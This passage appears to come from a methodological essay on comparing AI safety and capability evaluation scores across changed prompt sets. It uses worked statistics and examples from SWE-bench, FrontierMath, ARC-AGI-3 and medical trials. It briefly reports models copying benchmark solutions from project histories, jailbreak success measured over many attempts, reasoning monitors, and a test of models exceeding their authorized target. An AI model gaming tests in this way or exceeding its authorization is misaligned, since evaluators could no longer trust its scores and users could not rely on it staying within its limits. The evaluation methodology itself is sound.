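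The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, but it still amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A review by software agents under human supervision found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by engineers found faults in 249. Some tasks were too easy because their tests covered so little that incomplete solutions passed.

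The two benchmarks also show how much scores can differ between similar-looking tests. The best result on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9% about six months before the February audit. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI says frontier models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. The 74.9% and the 23.3% may come from different models or different months, so the gap between them does not exactly measure the effect of changing the prompt set. But a pass mark of 70%, which at least one model could meet on the older benchmark, would have been far above frontier models' scores on the newer one at the start of those eight months.

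Faulty prompts in a safety test are often harmless. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts behind the high compliance rates, they found requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. They judged that answering many of these would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. For the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two.

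Suppose that 20 of the 200 prompts in set B are harmless, but the judge counts any answer to them as misbehaviour. If a model answers all 20, as it should, they add ten percentage points to its misbehaviour rate. A method could remove those ten points only by making the model refuse harmless requests, and the team would record that as an improvement even though the model had become worse.

### Prompts seen in training

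A model has an advantage on a test prompt if its training data included the prompt and its answer, and it loses that advantage when an evaluator replaces the prompt. Evaluators call this *contamination*. OpenAI looked for it in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public code that many model developers train on. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce either the original programmers' solution or specific wording from the task description.

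OpenAI had already noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release of the software introduced that parameter.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it asked its questions, although OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints that gave too much away. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro. Solutions can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects'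 change histories.

A developer's access to test prompts does not always lead to a higher score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, the opposite of what a leak would produce. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, compared with 42% of the others. Epoch reported that neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few problems in Tier 4, even a 30-point gap is weak evidence.

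For the team's misbehaviour rate, contamination would usually make the old baseline too low. If developers had used a fifth of set A's prompts in the base model's earlier safety training, the model might misbehave on 10% of those prompts and 47.5% of the rest, which gives the old baseline of 40%. On fresh prompts similar to the rest, it would misbehave about 47.5% of the time. A method that reduced this rate by ten percentage points, to 37.5%, would be a real improvement but would still fail the old pass mark.

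### Prompts chosen because an earlier model failed

When models do well on most of a test, a natural response is to keep the prompts they still get wrong. Ailem and colleagues used two benchmarks that were built using model failures. For ANLI, a test of logical inference, people tried to fool a model over several rounds to make the examples harder. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the builders selected machine-written wrong answers that models often mistook for right ones.

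A model may fail a prompt partly by chance and pass it on the next attempt. A group of prompts selected because the model failed them will therefore produce fewer failures the second time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Take set A with 250 mild and 250 pressing prompts, and suppose that the base model has a 20% chance of misbehaving on each mild prompt and a 60% chance on each pressing one. In the first run it misbehaves on about 50 mild and 150 pressing prompts. The team collects these 200 into a new set, on which the base model's recorded rate is 100% by construction. It then runs the same model on them again. The expected number of misbehaving responses is

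$$50 \times 0.20 + 150 \times 0.60 = 100$$

or 50% of the set. A team that compared this second run with the recorded 100% would think that misbehaviour had halved. If it had applied a useless method between the runs, it would have credited the method with the improvement. The 300 prompts that it left out would move the other way, from 0% to about 33%.

The size of the drop depends on how consistently the model responds. If $p$ is the chance of misbehaviour on a prompt and $\mu$ is its average over the universe, the rate on a second run of the failed prompts is

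$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mu + \rho(1 - \mu)$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between prompts. In the example $\rho$ is 1/6, which gives 50%. With the median of 0.744 from the LeetCode experiment, the second run would give about 85%. If the model always responded to a given prompt in the same way, $\rho$ would be 1 and there would be no drop at all.

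For example, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 old FrontierMath Tier 4 problems when Epoch AI tested it through the ChatGPT website. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it also solved six in a later run on Epoch's own testing software, but it solved eight different problems across the two runs. The second time, it therefore solved two problems that it had failed before and failed two that it had solved. On a set made of its 42 earlier failures, its score would have risen from 0% to about 5%. On a set made of its six earlier successes, it would have fallen from 100% to 67%. These changes involve only a few problems, and chance may not be the only reason for them because the two runs used different tools.

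The 50% in the running example is also higher than the 40% baseline on set A, because selecting failures raised the share of pressing prompts from half to three quarters. The team would see a large fall if it compared the new score with the failures it had recorded, and a rise of ten points if it compared it with the old baseline, even though the base model is the same in both comparisons.

Selection also distorts comparisons between models. A second model with the same 20% and 60% chances of misbehaving would score about 50% on the new set. It would look far safer than the first model, with its recorded 100%, although the two are equally likely to misbehave on every prompt.

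Selecting prompts by a model's results over many attempts reduces the role of chance, as when OpenAI chose SWE-bench tasks using o3's results over 64 attempts. But repeated attempts do not remove faulty prompts, and selecting prompts that a model fails tends to increase the share that are faulty. The tasks that OpenAI confirmed were flawed made up 16% of SWE-bench Verified, but 59% of the tasks selected for o3's failures.

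In a safety test, the same filter concentrates the judge's false alarms. Suppose the base model misbehaves on 200 of set A's 500 prompts, and the judge flags 90% of the misbehaviour and 5% of the acceptable responses. The judge then flags 195 responses, 15 of them by mistake. Those false alarms are 3% of set A but almost 8% of a new set built from the flagged prompts. If the judge makes the same mistakes on the next run, a method that eliminated all misbehaviour would still score close to 8%.

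## The argument against reusing the old threshold, and the objections to it

The case against judging a method on set B by a pass mark from set A has three premises:

1. The modified model's score on the new set, minus the base model's score on the old set, equals the method's effect on the new set, plus the set effect, plus noise.
2. That difference is a single number, so it can't show how much comes from the method and how much from the prompts.
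3. The old threshold attributes the whole difference, apart from noise, to the method.

If the premises hold, passing the old threshold on new prompts is evidence for a method only to the extent that the team knows from another source how much the change in prompts affects scores. Several of the objections propose such a source.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

Write $\hat{p}$ for a score and $\mu$ for an average over a universe, with superscripts for the base model and the modified model. The first premise is then

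$$\hat{p}^{\text{mod}}_B - \hat{p}^{\text{base}}_A = (\mu^{\text{mod}}_B - \mu^{\text{base}}_B) + (\mu^{\text{base}}_B - \mu^{\text{base}}_A) + \varepsilon$$

The first bracket is the method's effect on prompts like those in set B. The second is the set effect with sampling noise removed, and $\varepsilon$ is the combined noise in the two scores.

The base model's average on the new prompts, $\mu^{\text{base}}_B$, appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out and the difference on the left gives no information about it. In the running example the difference is 31% − 40%, or −9 points. Leaving noise aside, the method removed 19 points of misbehaviour if the base model's average on the new prompts is 50%, nine points if it is 40%, and none if it is 31%. If the average is 30%, the method made the model slightly worse.

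The table compares two methods that a team might test on 200 new prompts with the old pass mark of 35.7%. One has no effect. The other reduces misbehaviour on pressing prompts from 60% to 45% and does not change the rate on mild prompts.

| Universe of the new prompts | Base model's average | Useless method passes | Average with the working method | Working method passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A's | 40% | 11% | 32.5% | 84% |
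| Set B's | 30% | 96% | 26.3% | over 99% |
| Set C's | 60% | almost never | 45% | under 1% |

The useless method nearly always passes on set B, while a method that removes a quarter of the misbehaviour fails more than 99% of the time on set C. A team could therefore put a useless safeguard into a product or abandon a good one.

The two methods also get nearly the same verdicts as each other on set B, and again on set C. Suppose the team initially thinks its method is equally likely to be the useless one or the working one. A pass on prompts like those in set A raises the probability that it is the working one to 88%, while a pass on set B raises it only to 51%.

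### Whether the quantities are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They set two conditions for comparing scores. First, it has to make sense to compare the scores' *estimands*, the population quantities that the scores estimate. They call this condition *conceptual coherence*. Second, each score has to be a valid measurement of its estimand.

They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Suppose researchers compared survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the standard one. A large enough trial would make the difference statistically significant, but it would not show that the new treatment is better. The two numbers describe different things, and confidence intervals account only for sampling variation. The team in the example similarly compares two different estimands, the base model's average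 on set A's universe and the modified model's average on set B's.

Estimands can also differ when the prompts are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study by Huang and colleagues of *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues reported that their technique succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and an existing one on 31%. For the existing technique, they generated one response per prompt. For their own, they generated 392 responses, used a scoring model to pick the most promising and counted a success if the judge flagged that one. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a prompt each time, it will comply at least once in 392 attempts with a probability of

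$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Counting a prompt as a success if any of several responses complies can raise the success rate a great deal, even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues used this rule when they sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. The rate was 83%, compared with the 31% Chu and colleagues found from single responses. The two studies used different judges, so the number of attempts may not explain the entire gap. But a pass mark based on single responses can't apply to a test that counts the worst of 50.

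### New prompts from the same recipe

A team might object to the second premise by saying that it does know the set effect. It wrote set B the same way as set A, so the effect should be about zero.

This reply succeeds if the team divided the prompts at random. Miller considers two models whose developers tested them on different random subsets of one evaluation. An analyst can still compare the scores, using the standard error of the difference:

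$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

If sets A and B were random subsets of one collection, the second bracket in the decomposition would be zero. The difference of −9 points would have a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval from −16.7 to −1.3. Because the interval excludes zero, the team would have evidence that the method works. The team should still judge the result by this interval instead of the 35.7% mark.

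Following the same instructions twice is a weaker guarantee. The interval ends only 1.3 points below zero, so it would include zero if the base model's average were 1.3 points lower on set B's universe. The instructions would have to produce two universes that match to within about a point. The researchers who rebuilt ImageNet's test set followed the original procedure closely, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.

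Scores can shift even when the questions stay the same. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests the reading of American students aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1986, the 9- and 17-year-olds did much worse than in 1984. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that this was apparently the first abnormal result in the assessment's 18 years, and that officials delayed publication by at least four months to investigate.

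In the first investigation, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out that changes in the assessment process had caused the declines, and they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. The measured drop combined any change in the students with any change in the test.

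Officials needed new data to separate them, so they tested students again in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they concluded reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992), in an article on the assessment's methods, likewise attributed part of the drop to changes such as question order.

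According to the 1990 analysis, the results were still not fully understood, and its advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP left the 1986 scores out of its published trend. The team in the example has changed the measure more than NAEP did, because none of set B's prompts come from set A. But the team has an easier remedy if it has kept the base model, because it can run that model unchanged on set B, whereas NAEP could not give the 1986 test to students as they were in 1984.

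### A wider interval

Someone who accepts that the set effect is unknown might still keep the old baseline and widen the interval around it. A prediction interval already allows for noise in the new score, and a further term could allow for differences between universes.

Suppose the base model's average varies from one universe to another with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Sets A and B each have their own deviation, so the lower edge of the widened interval is

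$$0.40 - 1.96\sqrt{0.24\left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{200}\right) + 2\tau^2}$$

With $\tau$ at 5 percentage points, the pass mark falls to 24.0%. A useless method would now pass on set B only about 3% of the time. But the working method from the table would pass there only about one time in five, and it would almost never pass on prompts like those in sets A and C. Testing more prompts would help little, because the $\tau$ term does not shrink. Even with unlimited prompts in both sets, the pass mark would rise only to 26.1%.

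The team also needs a value for $\tau$, which it can't estimate from its results on set A. It would have to run one unchanged model on several prompt sets, which is more work than running the base model on set B.

A wide interval can still be enough when the method's effect is very large. If the modified model misbehaved on 2% of set B, the team could be fairly confident that the method had worked, because an unmodified model that averages 40% on one set is unlikely to average 2% on another written for the same purpose. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) similarly say in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* that a comparison with earlier patients may be adequate if a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died.

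### What medicine learned from historical controls

Those earlier patients are *historical controls*. Doctors give everyone in a study the new treatment and compare the results with records of people who had the standard one. The difference in outcomes includes the effect of any change in the patients or their care since those records were made, just as the team's −9 points includes the effect of any change in the prompts.

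To test how much this matters, Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982), in *Randomized Versus Historical Controls*, compared randomized trials with historically controlled trials on six therapeutic questions. According to Altman's summary, the trials with historical controls consistently gave more favorable results for the same treatments. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* adds that the historical control groups had worse outcomes than the randomized ones, which made the new treatments look better, and that the bias appeared to be impossible to correct statistically.

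Later evidence is mixed. *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy. II* (Miller, Colditz and Mosteller, 1989) measured how likely a surgical patient was to do better on a new treatment than on the standard one, with 0.50 meaning even odds. For treatments aimed at a patient's main disease, the average was 0.56 in 20 randomized trials and 0.63 in 19 trials whose controls came from outside the study. But in 113 reports from general medicine, *How study design affects outcomes in comparisons of therapy. I* (Colditz, Miller and Mosteller, 1989) found about the same average gain for most study designs.

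These two surveys are weaker evidence on this point than the 1982 comparison, because the designs they covered may have tested different treatments, while Sacks and his colleagues compared designs on the same therapeutic questions. Together, the studies suggest that historical controls sometimes give the right answer and sometimes exaggerate a benefit, and a doctor with only one historically controlled trial can't tell which has happened.

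Changing the prompt set can bias results for or against a new method. Comparisons with historical patients tended to make new treatments look better, because those patients tended to do worse. A new prompt set may be easier or harder than the old one, but a team that replaces its prompts because models have become too good at them will probably make the new ones harder. The old threshold would then tend to reject methods that work.

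Evaluators also have an advantage over doctors, because they can send the same 200 prompts to both models. Doctors often can't give one patient both treatments and compare the results, so they need a second group of patients and randomize to make the groups similar.

Peto and Pike also describe a good use for old results. If the control group in a randomized trial does much worse than earlier patients did, an apparent benefit from the treatment is more likely to be a fluke. A team that runs the base model on set B can make a similar check against the old 40%. A rate of 75% might be due to the new prompts, but it would be worth looking for a broken judge or wrong settings before testing any methods.

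### Stable rankings

Models often keep roughly the same order when the prompts change. The ImageNet classifiers, for example, lost accuracy on the new photographs but mostly kept their ranks. If the order doesn't change, the choice of prompt set might seem unimportant.

Stable rankings do help a team choose between methods. If the team tests five methods on set B, the one with the lowest misbehaviour rate will probably also do well on similar prompts, as long as the differences are larger than the noise. But all five could be worse than the base model, which isn't in the ranking because nobody has run it on set B.

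The team could fill this gap if it had also tested the modified model on set A. If the modified model did better than the base model there, and models rank in the same order on both sets, the method should also help on set B. But this conclusion relies on comparing the two models on set A and doesn't use the old pass mark on set B.

A stable ranking of models is not enough to justify reusing a pass mark, because a pass mark depends on the scores themselves, and those shifted for every ImageNet classifier. If the shift follows a regular pattern across many models, a team may be able to convert scores from one set to the other. This conversion is called *linking*, and it requires results on both sets.

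### A larger old set

The old baseline has a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with roughly 3.3 for a new one, because set A has 500 prompts and set B has only 200. This greater precision may seem like a reason to prefer the old baseline.

But the old baseline is a precise estimate of the average on set A's universe. As an estimate of the average on set B's, its typical error combines the standard error with the difference between the two universes:

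$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + (\mu^{\text{base}}_B - \mu^{\text{base}}_A)^2}$$

If the base model's averages on the two prompt sets are 40% and 30%, using the old baseline as an estimate for set B gives a typical error of 10.2 points. Running the base model on set B's 200 prompts would give a typical error of 3.2 points. The old baseline is the better estimate only if the two averages are within about 2.6 points of each other.

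Preferring the old baseline makes more sense when the new set is tiny. With 20 new prompts, a new baseline would have a standard error of about 10 points, and the old one could be just as good despite a 10-point difference between the universes. Neither would be much use for detecting a modest improvement. But these figures understate the value of a new baseline, because when both models answer the same prompts, they tend to do badly on the same ones, which removes some of the noise from the difference between their scores.

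### Cut-offs that do transfer

One recent experiment appears to support reusing thresholds. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied ways to detect false statements in long answers. Their software splits an answer into sentences or single claims, gives each one a confidence score, and flags those below a cut-off as probably false. Many of the scoring procedures, or *scorers*, check whether the model repeats a claim when it answers the same question again.

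The researchers asked whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset would work on another. They used Llama 4 Maverick's answers to two sets of prompts, one asking for biographies and the other for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They chose the best cut-off on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. They then repeated the test with the cut-off from the other dataset.

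Bouchard and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that the software accepts. Moving the cut-off between datasets reduced F1 by at most 0.028 for claims and 0.049 for sentences. Moving it between scorers could reduce F1 far more, in one case from 0.699 to 0.209. They concluded that a cut-off can be reused on a new subject with little loss as long as the scorer stays the same.

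The small losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because there was little F1 to lose. If a share $a$ of the claims is true, software that accepts every claim gets an F1 of $2a/(1+a)$. The last column of this table gives this F1, calculated from the accuracy the researchers reported for Llama 4 Maverick. The other results are for the scorers that check whether repeated answers support a statement.

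| What the software scored | Dataset | Own cut-off | Cut-off from the other dataset | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Biographies | 0.840 | 0.812 | about 0.81 |
| Claims | Science and geography | 0.844 | 0.829 | about 0.85 |
| Sentences | Biographies | 0.625 | 0.576 | about 0.58 |
| Sentences | Science and geography | 0.699 | 0.681 | about 0.70 |

In all four rows, the transferred cut-off did no better than accepting everything. On the biographies, the cut-off chosen for that dataset did slightly better.

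A cut-off for single responses can transfer perfectly to a new prompt set even when a pass mark for the average, like the team's, does not. Suppose a judge scores each response from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counts as misbehaviour. If misbehaving responses usually score about 0.8 and acceptable ones about 0.2 on both prompt sets, the cut-off will separate them equally well on both. The base model's misbehaviour rate could still be 40% on set A and 30% on set B, because set B has more mild prompts.

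Cut-offs for single responses can fail too, as Zhou, Resck and colleagues found when they applied one cut-off to several languages. The large losses between scorers are also a reason to keep the same judge when the prompts change.

### The cost of another run

The last objection is practical. A team may accept the argument but say it can't afford to run the base model again.

For the team in the example, another run means 200 more responses and 200 more judgments, as many as the modified model required. The team can reuse the new baseline for every later method it tests on set B under the same settings, so ten methods would need eleven runs instead of ten.

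If the budget allows only 200 responses in total, the team could send 100 of the prompts to both models. With misbehaviour rates near 30%, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 6.5 points if the results are not negatively correlated. Sending all 200 prompts to the modified model and comparing it with the old baseline has a standard error of 3.9 points, but this excludes the set effect. By the same calculation as before, testing both models on 100 prompts is more accurate once the universes' averages differ by more than about 5 points.

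Saving time is a better reason to reuse the old threshold when people have to spend hours judging each response, and sometimes the team can't run the base model again because the developer has withdrawn it. The team can then report the modified model's 31% on set B without claiming an improvement. If it has kept set A and the base model's responses, it can also test the modified model on set A, where the 40% baseline does apply. That won't work if the team dropped set A because its prompts had leaked into the modified model's training data.

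## Measuring a fresh base-model baseline

The team now runs the base model on set B, and it misbehaves on 60 of the 200 prompts (30%). The model modified with the method that passed the old threshold misbehaves on 62 (31%), slightly more than the base model, so its apparent nine-point gain came from changing the prompts. A model modified with a second method misbehaves on 44 (22%), eight points below the new baseline.

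The comparison is only fair if both models take the same test. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the prompts and give the set a version number.
2. Fix the judge, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the tools and the number of attempts per prompt.
3. Run the base model before any method.
4. Check that its score is not close to 0% or 100%.
5. Choose how many prompts to use and how many times to repeat each one.
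6. Run the models and store every result under its prompt.

The team measures the base model first because a team that has already seen a method's results can adjust the test in the method's favour, even unintentionally. The second method misbehaves on ten prompts where the base model doesn't. If the team reread those ten after seeing the results and dropped six as ambiguous, the gain would rise from 8.0 to 11.3 points. Reviewers checking for faulty prompts should not know which model failed on which prompt.

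### The prompts and settings

A version number should cover the exact text of each prompt and any files that come with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned comparison in which one system would have received a code repository in its original form and the other a transformed copy. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed, even though their names matched. The book also cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues on 53 tasks, in which changing only the formatting produced a median spread of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy. The models were from 2023, but a team that tidied its prompts between runs could create a difference almost as large as the second method's.

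Settings can affect scores even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one configuration and 99.9% in another. The main difference was the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, which the table separates.

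| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the other. A team that changed a setting between its two runs therefore couldn't correct for the change by subtracting a constant.

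Mixing settings also exaggerates differences between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which the gap between the models is 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the reasoning and condensing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

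ARC Prize uses the first harness to compare models under identical conditions and the second to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A team testing a safety method will usually want the settings its users will have. For example, OpenAI runs its safety evaluations of ChatGPT models at the lowest available reasoning effort, because most use happens there, and its capability evaluations at the highest.

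Some teams lower the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to get a steadier baseline. Miller advises against this unless the model will run at that temperature in use. In the earlier case, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single result has a variance of 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can remove up to two thirds of it. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on prompts where that chance was above one half and always fails on those where it was below. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between prompts, which repeated answers can't reduce. In another of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature changes the score itself, from 67% to 75%.

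The effect of temperature also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings, with 49 responses for each. The share of single responses that complied stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one compliant response out of 49 rose steadily with temperature, because more prompts had a small chance of getting a compliant response. If the team counts a prompt as failed when any attempt fails, it has to give both models it is comparing the same number of attempts.

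Some settings have to be adjusted, since a new model may fail for trivial reasons such as a badly formatted tool call. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, chooses the supporting software and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs a separate, larger test set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A team can do the same if it puts as much effort into tuning the base model as into tuning the method. Otherwise, part of the measured gain will come from the extra tuning.

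A provider can change a model without changing its name. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, OpenAI warns that scores for live models come from their latest versions and may differ from scores at launch. Jarmak recommends recording the exact version or, if the provider doesn't offer one, the dates of the test. If weeks pass between the baseline and a method's test, the team should rerun the base model alongside the method.

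### Judge errors that differ between models

Using the same judge for both models isn't enough if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automatic judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A method that changes how a model phrases its answers could cause the same problem.

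With $\alpha$ again as a model's true misbehaviour rate, and TPR and FPR as the judge's true and false positive rates, the expected difference between the two scores is

$$\left[\text{TPR}_{\text{base}}\,\alpha_{\text{base}} + \text{FPR}_{\text{base}}(1-\alpha_{\text{base}})\right] - \left[\text{TPR}_{\text{mod}}\,\alpha_{\text{mod}} + \text{FPR}_{\text{mod}}(1-\alpha_{\text{mod}})\right]$$

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference simplifies to $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(\alpha_{\text{base}} - \alpha_{\text{mod}})$. With a judge that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses, the measured difference is 85% of the true one. The team would underestimate a good method's effect, but it wouldn't see an effect where there was none.

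If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, their scores can differ even when their true rates of misbehaviour are the same. Suppose both models misbehave on 30% of prompts, but the method makes the answers longer and more hedged, so the judge catches only 65% of the modified model's misbehaviour, compared with 90% of the base model's. With a false-alarm rate of 5% for both, the base model's expected score is 30.5% and the modified model's is 23.0%. The method appears to reduce misbehaviour by 7.5 percentage points, although the true rate hasn't changed.

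To detect this, people have to grade a sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them. The sample must include responses that the judge passed, since the missed misbehaviour is there. The team can then estimate the error rates for each model separately and solve for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{score} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This correction gives 30% for both models when applied to the two scores above. Its accuracy depends on the hand grading. With 60 truly misbehaving responses from each model, the team would measure the 25-point gap between the judge's catch rates to within about 14 points, which is enough to notice the problem but too rough for a precise correction.

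Overall agreement between the judge and humans can hide the problem, because it averages over the two kinds of error and often over several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that its automatic grader of factual claims agreed with human graders 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify errors the humans had missed. This is reassuring about the grader's general quality, but comparing two models also depends on whether the grader misses errors equally often for each.

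When a judge's bias depends on something measurable, a developer can correct for it directly. Longer answers can earn more points on HealthBench, a test of health advice. OpenAI estimated the size of this effect by running several models at different levels of verbosity. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), it therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers at the same rate.

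Sometimes the scores can't be corrected. OpenAI tests whether a monitoring model can detect misbehaviour by reading another model's written reasoning, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) attributes much of the decline to mismatched grading. In one group, the monitoring model flagged generally suspicious behaviour, while the grader counted only a specific kind of failure. OpenAI decided to leave both groups out of future system cards until it had better versions.

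### A baseline with room to move

If the base model rarely misbehaves on the new prompts, even a perfect method can't show a statistically significant improvement. Suppose the base model misbehaves on 4 of 200 prompts and a method eliminates all four failures. If changes were equally likely in either direction, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The team needs at least six changes to meet the usual 5% standard, so the base model must misbehave on at least 3% of the 200 prompts.

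A score near 100% can also hide a real effect. Suppose a test gives the model ten attempts at each prompt and counts any misbehaviour as a failure. If the base model has a 60% chance of misbehaving per attempt, it fails almost every prompt. If a method halves that chance to 30%, the model still fails 97% of prompts. A very high score may mean that the judge is flagging everything, so someone should read a few dozen responses before going further.

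OpenAI replaced its standard safety test of requests for disallowed content because recent models scored close to perfectly on it. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing the results. The replacement, *Production Benchmarks*, contains harder, multi-turn conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

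Harder prompts produce enough violations to measure, but the score no longer estimates how often users will see misbehaviour. For its GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI also tried a sample that resembled real traffic, and estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy, which is about one violation in 2,100. A test of 200 such prompts would usually find none, so it couldn't detect an improvement.

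If a team chooses prompts because the base model failed them, regression to the mean makes the failed outputs useless as a baseline, so the team has to run the base model on those prompts again.

A fresh run doesn't remove all of the bias, because some prompts consistently cause one model to misbehave but not another. Suppose the base model and the modified model each always misbehave on 30% of the prompt universe, and half of each model's failures are shared. The method has not reduced the overall rate of misbehavior. But on a set made from the base model's failures, the base model misbehaves on 100% of prompts in every run and the modified model on 50%. Selecting prompts with a third model, or adding a random sample of prompts, makes the comparison fairer.

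This makes it harder to interpret a large improvement that OpenAI reported in October 2025. OpenAI had created new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance, again around cases where existing models fell short, and it ran the August version of ChatGPT's default model on them retrospectively. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% for the August model to 92.6% for the October one on the mental health set, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. Rerunning the August model gave the October scores a proper baseline. Large gains are also plausible because OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on these behaviours. But if the August model's own failures helped to determine the prompts, the gains on other prompts of this kind are probably smaller.

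A prompt set can also become too easy within a single model generation. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Any team that uses Astra as its base model will need harder prompts to measure any improvement, because the rate can't fall below zero.

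### Paired differences

The second method scored eight points below the base model. The team compares the models prompt by prompt to find out how much of the gap could be due to chance.

| | Second method misbehaves | Second method behaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model misbehaves | 34 | 26 | 60 |
| Base model behaves | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

For each prompt $i$, let $d_i$ be the base model's result minus the modified model's. It is 1 on the 26 prompts that only the base model failed, −1 on the 10 that only the modified model failed, and 0 on the other 164. The *paired difference* $\bar{d}$ is the average of these values, here 16/200 or 0.08. Miller gives its standard error as

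$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

When every result is 0 or 1, this is almost exactly

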